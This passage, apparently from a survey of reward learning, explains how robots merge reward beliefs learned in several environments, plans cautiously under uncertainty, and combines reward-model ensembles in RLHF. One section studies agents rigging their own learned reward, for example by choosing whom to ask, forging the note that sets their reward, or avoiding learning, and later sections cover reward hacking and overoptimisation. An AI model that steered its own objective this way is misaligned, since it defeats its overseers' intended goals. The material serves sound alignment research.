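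| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopping robot | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| Running robot | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimming robot | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Using several environments beat using one in nearly every case, but choosing them at random did slightly better than choosing them deliberately in two of the four tasks. The first two columns differ by at most about one and a half standard errors. In a fifth task, with a four-legged robot, all three methods did worse than random behaviour.

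### When careful choice pays

Villin and colleagues provided stronger evidence for choosing carefully in 2026. For each combination of reward weights, their method divides the information another visit would add by the information the robot already has. The robot then visits the environment with the largest ratio.

Suppose a robot can visit ten dry tracks, each of which gives 10 units of information about hard stops, and one wet track, which gives 2 units about skidding. After one visit to each, it has 100 units about hard stops and 2 about skidding. Another dry visit would add 10% to what it knows about hard stops, while another wet visit would double what it knows about skidding. The robot keeps returning to the wet track until another visit to either kind of track would add the same percentage, and from then on it spends about half its visits there. If it took the tracks in turn, it would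 spend one visit in eleven on the wet track.

The paper proves that the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent combinations of weights the environments can reveal, not on how many environments there are. The guarantee does not fully extend to new environments that depend on other combinations.

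The proof requires the robot to begin by visiting the environments in turn until its estimates are reliable, but in the experiments it usually did better without this phase. In a set of 100 random mazes, it needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as a robot that took the mazes in turn did with 100. The researchers also took rewards learned from 100 demonstrations in ten environments, some nearly alike and others very different, and tested them in 1,000 new environments. The worst loss was 0.126 without the initial phase, 0.136 with it, 0.165 for the regret method, 0.196 for taking turns and 0.244 for learning from a single environment. When the ten environments were all about equally different from one another, taking turns did almost as well as the best method.

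Kleine Buening and colleagues considered mazes uninformative if the expert could not reach any goal, but the 2026 method often chose such mazes. Its simulated expert moves at random when it can reach nothing of value, which reveals that all the reachable squares are equally good. A real person might stop instead, so this inference depends heavily on the model of the expert.

A teacher who already knows the true reward can choose even more efficiently. Larian and colleagues treat each piece of error-free feedback as a constraint on the reward weights, such as "this path scores at least as much as that one". Their algorithm repeatedly adds the environment that can supply the most new constraints, then chooses feedback within those environments in the same way. They generated 50 environments for each of two grid-world tasks and held out 10 for testing. Feedback from about 4 to 12 environments,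 depending on the task and the kind of feedback, gave zero or nearly zero regret in the held-out environments. The same amount of randomly chosen feedback did worse.

A robot that is still learning cannot copy this method exactly, because it does not know which of two paths the owner prefers. But the result suggests that a few well-chosen environments can be enough. Learning from demonstrations took the fewest environments, and learning from emergency stops took the most.

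### When the agent can steer what it learns

The methods above choose environments to learn from them. A robot that earns reward while it learns has another motive, because it may expect to score more under one reward function than another. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that a learning process should have.

They describe a learning process by the probability P(R | h) that it gives each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if this probability comes entirely from learning which world the agent is in:

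P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

The sum is over possible worlds μ. A world here includes everything that determines the agent's observations, such as how each person would answer a question. The agent's actions can affect how much it learns about the world, but they can't change which reward is correct in that world.

The process is unriggable if the agent's policy π cannot change the expected reward function,

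Σ P(h | π) E[R | h],

where the sum is over complete histories. The same must hold from every point along the way.

The paper's main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as their goal. Banking is easier and earns 10 points if it is the goal, while medicine earns 1. Whether the child can steer the result depends on what they believe about the parents:

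| The child's belief | Riggable | Influenceable |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | No | No |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin flip | No | Yes |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, the child chooses the goal by choosing whom to ask. In the middle row, the odds of each answer are the same for both parents, so the child cannot expect to gain by picking one parent over the other. Yet if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", no fact about the world determines which goal is right.

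An agent can still exploit a process that is influenceable but not riggable. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the flip, the agent can reverse its goal so that it wants the other side to win. The goal is still equally likely to be a white win or a black win, but the agent gains from the reversal because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

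Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds only in a weaker sense. For every unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process, possibly with a larger set of worlds, has the same expected reward function after every history and so the same optimal behaviour. This equivalent process may use strange rewards. For the middle row of the table, one such process gives the child 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward if both parents would say "banker". The theorem therefore does not make the chess player's behaviour any more acceptable.

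Riggable processes can lead to wasteful behaviour. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either goal, the child in the last row still asks her, because that earns 9 points (10 − 1) and asking the father earns only 1. Asking the father would have been better under both goals. The paper proves that a process is riggable exactly when its rewards can be relabelled so that the best policy sacrifices reward in this way, with certainty and under every possible goal.

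An agent may also choose not to learn. In a small grid world, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor" if asked. If it asked neither, its goal would stay an even mixture of the two careers, so it went straight to the money without asking. It scored 4.9 points under that mixture but −0.1 under the doctor reward.

The proposed remedy is to use the reward that the agent would have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy. For example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope within the next hour can write the note itself. It gains nothing by forging the note if its goal is the reward that someone would have written if the agent had been switched off. The remedy makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but somebody has to choose the default policy, and the agent has to work out what it would have learned under that policy. The paper also warns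 that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the remedy may conflict with letting people correct the agent later.

### Which merging rules can drift

A robot that updates one belief by Bayes' rule cannot expect an experiment to move that belief in a particular direction. If it gives result o the probability P(o), its expected belief in θ after the experiment is

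Σ P(o) · p(θ)P(o | θ) / P(o) = p(θ) Σ P(o | θ) = p(θ).

The sums are over the possible results. This holds for every experiment the robot could choose, so it cannot rig its belief about a fixed fact, such as what its owner wants, by choosing which experiment to run.

The linear pool can drift if the robot updates each posterior separately and averages them again with the same weights. Let Pᵢ(o) be the probability that source i gives to result o, and let P(o) be the weighted average of these probabilities. The expected pooled belief is then

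Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ(θ) Σₒ P(o | θ) P(o) / Pᵢ(o).

If every source makes the same prediction, the ratios P(o)/Pᵢ(o) are all 1 and the expected belief equals the current belief. Otherwise, the two usually differ.

Suppose both sources in the two-room example will see a test that reads positive with probability 0.9 under "speed" and 0.3 otherwise. The kitchen posterior gives a positive result a probability of 0.72 and the workshop posterior gives it 0.33, so the pool gives it 0.525. The belief in "speed" then changes as follows:

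| | Kitchen | Workshop | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.700 | 0.050 | 0.375 |
| After a positive result | 0.875 | 0.136 | 0.506 |
| After a negative result | 0.250 | 0.007 | 0.129 |

The expected pooled belief in "speed" is 0.525 × 0.506 + 0.475 × 0.129 = 0.327, so before the robot sees the result, it expects to become less confident.

Other tests raise the belief. If a positive result has probability 0.5 under "speed", 0.9 under "care" and 0.1 under "both", the expected belief in "speed" rises to 0.393. Suppose the robot will earn 10 points if the owner wants only speed and 1 point otherwise, whatever it does. It currently expects 4.38 points, but running this test first raises its forecast to 4.53. It would therefore give up 0.1 points to run a test that cannot improve anything it does, which is the same certain waste as in the example of the child and the mother.

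The geometric pool avoids this when both sources see the test, because it is externally Bayesian. If g is the pooled belief before the test, pooling the updated posteriors gives g(θ)P(o | θ) / P(o), where P(o) is now the probability of the result under g. The expected belief after the test is therefore g(θ), by the same cancellation as before. In the example, the belief in "speed" starts at 0.300, rises to 0.562 with probability 0.48 and falls to 0.058 with probability 0.52, which averages to 0.300. This holds only for the robot's own forecast. Someone who predicted the result with the linear pool would expect the robot's belief to rise to 0.323.

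But when a robot chooses which room to learn from, the new evidence often updates only that room's posterior. For each rule, the next table gives the belief in "speed" before the first test and the expected belief after it, calculated using that rule's own forecast.

| | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.375 | 0.300 | 0.179 |
| Both sources update | 0.327 | 0.300 | 0.273 |
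| Only the kitchen updates | 0.314 | 0.277 | 0.179 |

If the robot updates only the kitchen belief, the geometric pool drifts too, because it gives the new evidence half its proper strength. The product rule does not drift in that case, but it does if both sources include the same result and the robot counts it twice. None of the three rules drifts if the robot merges the beliefs once and then updates the merged belief directly. Updating the linear pool's weights by how well each source predicted the result also removes its drift.

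### Visits as votes

Some robots might weight each environment by how often they have visited it, on the assumption that more visits mean more evidence. This gives the robot a simpler way to shift its merged belief than choosing a test. Suppose it has visited the kitchen and the workshop once each, then makes eight more trips to the kitchen and learns nothing new. The kitchen's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which raises the belief in "speed" from 0.375 to 0.635 under the linear pool and from 0.300 to 0.630 under the geometric pool. The robot can predict this change with certainty, so under the scoring above it has a strong reason to keep returning to the kitchen.

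Visit counts can distort the belief even if the robot has no such motive. When the available environments were varied, the method of Villin and colleagues concentrated its visits on some of them because they were useful to learn from. Weighting by visit count would also have given those environments more influence over the rest of the belief.

The product rule has no weights to manipulate, and a visit that provides no evidence leaves its result unchanged. But the rule depends on the robot's model of each room. If the owner keeps slowing the robot down in the workshop because its motor is loud, every visit there adds more mistaken evidence for "care". A robot that plans with its own beliefs can't exploit this error because it doesn't foresee it. Trial-and-error training could still reinforce a habit of visiting whichever room leads to an easier reward.

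Designers who want to use a pool can fix the weights before the robot starts exploring. They could also adapt the remedy of Armstrong and colleagues by basing the weights on the visit counts that a fixed schedule would have produced. The robot could then go wherever it expects to learn most, and extra trips to the kitchen would not increase the kitchen's weight.

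## Acting on the merged belief

A merging rule affects a robot's behavior only through the plan the robot makes from the merged belief. The most common planning method uses only the average of that belief, so it discards any uncertainty that a cautious merging rule preserved.

### Planning with the mean

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy π earns θ·F(π) on average if the true weights are θ. With p as the merged belief, its expected reward is

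Σ p(θ) [θ·F(π)] = [Σ p(θ) θ]·F(π) = m·F(π),

where m is the mean weight vector. F(π) comes out of the sum because it does not depend on θ. A risk-neutral robot, like the one that Ratner and colleagues tested, therefore acts as if it were certain that the weights were m.

If source i has mean weights mᵢ, the linear pool has the mean

m = w₁m₁ + … + wₙmₙ,

so each source could report its mean and nothing else, and the robot would behave the same. With the geometric pool and the product rule, the mean also depends on the shapes of the posteriors. But even then, different beliefs can lead to the same plan. All three rules give the same mean for the two normal posteriors centred on 0 and 4, for example, so a risk-neutral robot would act identically under all of them, although the linear pool is far less certain.

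The mean is most misleading for a feature that no source covered. For example, if the robot's prior for lava is symmetric around zero, the mean stays at zero, so the robot will cross lava whenever that shortens its path.

### Three ways to do a job

Suppose in the third room the robot can hurry, work steadily, or use a second arm that lets it be both quick and careful but drains the battery. Hurrying gives 10 units of speed, steady work gives 4 units each of speed and care, and the second arm gives 9 units of each. The owner gains one point per unit of whatever they want. Draining the battery subtracts 6 points whichever reward is true.

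| | speed | care | both | Expected reward, linear pool | Expected reward, geometric pool | Expected reward, product rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurry | 10 | 0 | 10 | 6.25 | 7.00 | 8.21 |
| Work steadily | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5.00 | 5.60 | 6.56 |
| Use the second arm | 3 | 3 | 12 | 5.25 | 6.60 | 8.77 |

The robot hurries if it merges its beliefs with either pool, and uses the second arm if it merges them with the product rule. When "speed" and "care" are equally likely, using the second arm is better than hurrying exactly when "both" has a probability above one half, and only the product rule makes "both" that probable.

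Without the battery, the rules would rank all policies in the same order here, because each gives speed and care equal mean weights (0.625 under the linear pool and 0.82 under the product rule). The merging rule matters because the robot has to compare uncertain gains with a battery penalty it is sure of.

### Planning for the worst reward

A robot can account for the spread by sampling rewards from its belief and choosing the plan with the highest worst-case score across the sample. In the third room, it would work steadily, which earns at least 4 points under every reward.

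Worst-case planning doesn't use the probability of each reward in the sample, so the merging rule matters only through which rewards are sampled. In the motor example, where the owner wants only speed, the product rule gives the true reward a probability of 0.04%, and a sample of 100 rewards would miss it 96% of the time. The linear pool gives it 35%, so a sample of that size would almost certainly include it. Worst-case planning therefore offers little protection when the merging rule gives the true reward a very low probability.

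The method also requires a common zero point. Subtracting a constant from one column of the payoff table lowers every plan's expected reward by the same amount. This doesn't affect a risk-neutral choice, but it can change which plan has the best worst case. If the robot measures rewards relative to hurrying, hurrying scores 0 under all three rewards, while steady work scores −6 and the second arm −7 under "speed", so the robot hurries. If it measures them relative to the second arm, it uses the second arm. The robot chooses the baseline plan unless another plan beats it under every sampled reward.

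Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three baselines. One gives the starting state a reward of zero, so a robot that is very unsure tends to stay where it is. Another gives a reward of zero to the average features the robot would collect in the training environment, which favours familiar behaviour. The third compares each trajectory with all others available under the same reward. The training baseline worked best, which the researchers attributed to the similarity between their training and test maps. A robot that has learned in a kitchen and a workshop has two training baselines, one based on hurried behaviour and one on gentle behaviour, so someone must also decide how to merge them.

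### Lavaland

In 2017, the same researchers tested worst-case planning in Lavaland, a grid world in which a robot crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps had 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava, which the designer had never considered. They compared a robot that took the proxy reward literally with one that inferred a posterior over rewards from it and planned for the worst sampled reward. They counted the runs in which each robot touched lava.

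The experiment had four versions. In the simplest, lava had its own feature, which never appeared in training. In the next, the robot had two sensors that had always agreed in training, but lava gave the same reading as the target on one and the same reading as grass on the other. In the last two, the robot received 50 noisy measurements of each square instead of a label. The designer wanted to give 1 point for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one of these versions, the designer fitted a reward directly to the measurements, and in the other, the designer trained a classifier to recognise the three known terrains.

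The robot that inferred a posterior reliably avoided lava in the two simple versions and did about as well with rewards fitted to raw measurements. Both robots did worse with the classifier, which sometimes labelled lava as the target.

In preliminary tests, finding the worst reward separately for each step was safer than finding it once for the whole trajectory. The per-step minimum requires only that each dangerous terrain be penalised by at least one sampled reward, whereas the whole-trajectory minimum requires a single sampled reward that penalises all of them.

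The main experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from caution, because the literal robot neither inferred a posterior nor planned cautiously. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also pointed out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is less extreme than the worst case. It is a plan's average reward over some worst fraction of the belief, such as the worst 20%. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, choose the policy that maximises

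λ · (expected reward) + (1 − λ) · CVaR,

where λ = 1 is risk-neutral and λ = 0 considers only the bad cases. If X is the policy's reward and the worst fraction is 1 − α, then

CVaR = max over σ of {σ − E[max(σ − X, 0)] / (1 − α)}.

This form also works when the belief is a finite list of rewards, where the cut-off can fall inside a single reward's probability. Under the product rule, for example, "care" makes up 18 points of hurrying's worst 20%, and the other 2 points come from rewards under which hurrying earns 10. Hurrying therefore has a CVaR of about 1.0. With λ = 0.5 and the worst 20%, the three plans score:

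| | Linear pool | Product rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hurry | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| Work steadily | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| Use the second arm | 4.1 | 5.9 |

The robot with the linear pool works steadily instead of hurrying, because its extra uncertainty now makes it more cautious. The robot with the product rule still uses the second arm. The baseline still matters because CVaR also depends on which reward gives a plan a low value.

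Brown and colleagues find the best policy by linear programming, which handles thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. In one test, a factory could replace a machine's parts at high cost or let the machine age, which was cheap on average but occasionally disastrous. The test used 2,000 sampled rewards and measured risk by the worst 1% of cases. The risk-neutral policy never replaced parts. The most cautious policy always replaced them in the last of four stages of ageing and sometimes in the two before it. Policies in between had slightly lower expected reward than the risk-neutral one but did much better in the bad cases.

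In another test, the robot saw one demonstration that avoided red squares but did not cover the whole grid. The method beat both a worst-case method and a risk-neutral one on expected reward and on CVaR, measured relative to the demonstrator. But the researchers scored every policy with the same posterior that their method had used for planning, so the result shows that the optimisation works, but not whether the posterior was good. More recently, *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied CVaR to posteriors over both the rewards and the environment's transition probabilities.

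### Stopping to ask

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to using a reward posterior well. Even a risk-neutral robot needs the spread of its belief to decide whether a question is worthwhile. If the owner said exactly what they wanted, the robot would earn 10 points under "speed", 4 under "care" and 12 under "both". Under the linear pool, these scores average 8.25 points, 2 more than the robot expects from hurrying. Under the product rule, the gain from asking is 1.4 points. If an interruption loses the owner 1.7 points, the robot using the linear pool should ask, and the robot using the product rule should use its second arm.

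A robot that cannot reach its owner can sometimes keep its options open, as in the Cooking experiments. In other cases it has to choose, and its choice depends on how its designers weighed average outcomes against bad ones.

### Combining several reward models

Developers of language models make similar choices when they train several reward models on human comparisons and combine their scores. If each model is equally likely to be right, the average score is the expected reward under a linear pool. Optimising a learned score too hard often makes the true quality fall while the score keeps rising, a problem called overoptimisation.

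Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the scores of five reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. A much larger reward model served as the true reward. They first used each rule to select the best of up to 12,500 responses to each prompt. When 25% of the training labels were wrong, selecting by the mean led to overoptimisation, but selecting by either of the other two rules did not. All three rules improved final quality by up to about 75% over a single model. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance-penalised mean also needed a small penalty for moving far from the original language model to prevent overoptimisation.

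Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion with models trained on human preference data. The choice of combination rule made little difference, though the mean was usually the best or close to it. Whether the models shared their pretraining mattered more. On a summarisation task, the summaries selected by a single large reward model beat the original system's 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and to 90% with one whose members were pretrained separately. But all the members made some of the same errors. For example, after training for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data.

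Eisenstein and colleagues also ran into the baseline problem. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so each model's scores can include a different constant. The minimum might then come from whichever model has the lowest constant. They fixed this by training the models so that the two scores in each comparison sum to roughly zero. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) instead subtracts each model's average score on held-out data before taking the minimum, which is much like the training baseline in Lavaland.

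Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from one formula:

cautious reward = −τ ln E[exp(−r/τ)].

Here r is the uncertain reward, and τ sets the degree of caution. The formula approaches the mean as τ grows and the minimum as τ shrinks towards zero. If r has a normal distribution with variance σ², the result is exactly the mean minus σ²/(2τ). In the third room with τ = 5, the robot works steadily under the linear pool and uses the second arm under the product rule, as it did with CVaR.

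The variance version can fail badly when the belief is far from a normal distribution. Under the linear pool, the reward for hurrying has a mean of 6.25 and a variance of 23.4. With τ = 1, the variance version gives hurrying a score of −5.5, although hurrying can never earn less than 0. Hahami and colleagues still recommend this version for small ensembles, because five models provide too little information about the rest of the distribution. They add that the variance helps only if it tracks the models' real errors.

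*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou et al., 2026) combines reward models that estimate the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. The method trains a network to give more weight to the models that best explain held-out data, then multiplies each weight by exp(−r/τ) to favour lower estimates. It favours them because the training labels often come from a stronger language model than the one in use, so the estimates tend to be too high. When the method selected the best of 16 answers on four benchmarks, average accuracy was 56.5%, against 55.0% with an ordinary process reward model. Removing either step lowered accuracy by about 0.5 to 1.1 points on each benchmark.

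No combination rule can remove an error that all the models share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that it is impossible to detect such an error from the scores alone. If every model overrates long answers by two points, the scores are the same as if long answers really were two points better. Distinguishing the two cases requires an outside measure of quality. In one of the paper's audits, four models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

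Afrin and Shihab also used five models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% for both the minimum and the variance penalty, and 7.5% for the best single model. No rule differed reliably from the mean, though only 3% of the language model's attempts were correct, which left few correct answers to find. Averaged over all possible panels, using five models instead of one improved the selections and made the scores less inflated.

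### Checks before use

Ratner and colleagues could measure regret because they knew the true reward. A household robot doesn't know the true reward, but it can simulate new rooms and calculate its plan's regret under each reward in its merged belief. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) turns such calculations into a bound on regret at a chosen level of confidence. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses similar bounds to judge whether a robot has seen enough demonstrations.

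Any mistake in the belief carries over to these bounds. In the motor example, the product rule makes the robot use its second arm in the third room. Under the merged belief, this choice has a 99% chance of losing at most 1 point, but the owner wants only speed, so it actually loses 7. A more independent test leaves out one environment, merges the posteriors from the rest, and uses the proxy that the designer tuned in the omitted environment to measure regret there. This test needs many environments with overlapping features. With only a kitchen and a workshop, it would fail even if every model were correct, because neither room provides the evidence that the other does.

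To find features that no source covered, engineers can compare the variance of each weight before and after learning. If a weight's variance has hardly changed, they should treat any plan that depends on that feature as a guess. They can also check whether the belief clearly favors one of the two leading plans. The difference in reward between the plans has mean m·d and variance dᵀΣd, where d is the difference between their feature expectations, and m and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the weights. Under the product rule, the second arm beats hurrying by 0.56 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3.6, so the robot prefers the second arm only weakly.

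Engineers should also vary the pooling weights and the prior to see when the plan changes. With the linear pool, the robot hurries as long as the kitchen's weight is above about 0.35, so equal weights leave some margin. With the product rule, it uses its second arm as long as the prior probability of "both" is above 12%. The plan is more sensitive to the assumption that the evidence is independent. If the robot raises the likelihoods to a power of 3/4 to allow for dependence, "both" is barely probable enough to justify the second arm, and with a power of 1/2 the robot hurries instead. Engineers should therefore find out how independently the owner wrote the two proxies before they let the robot drain its battery.
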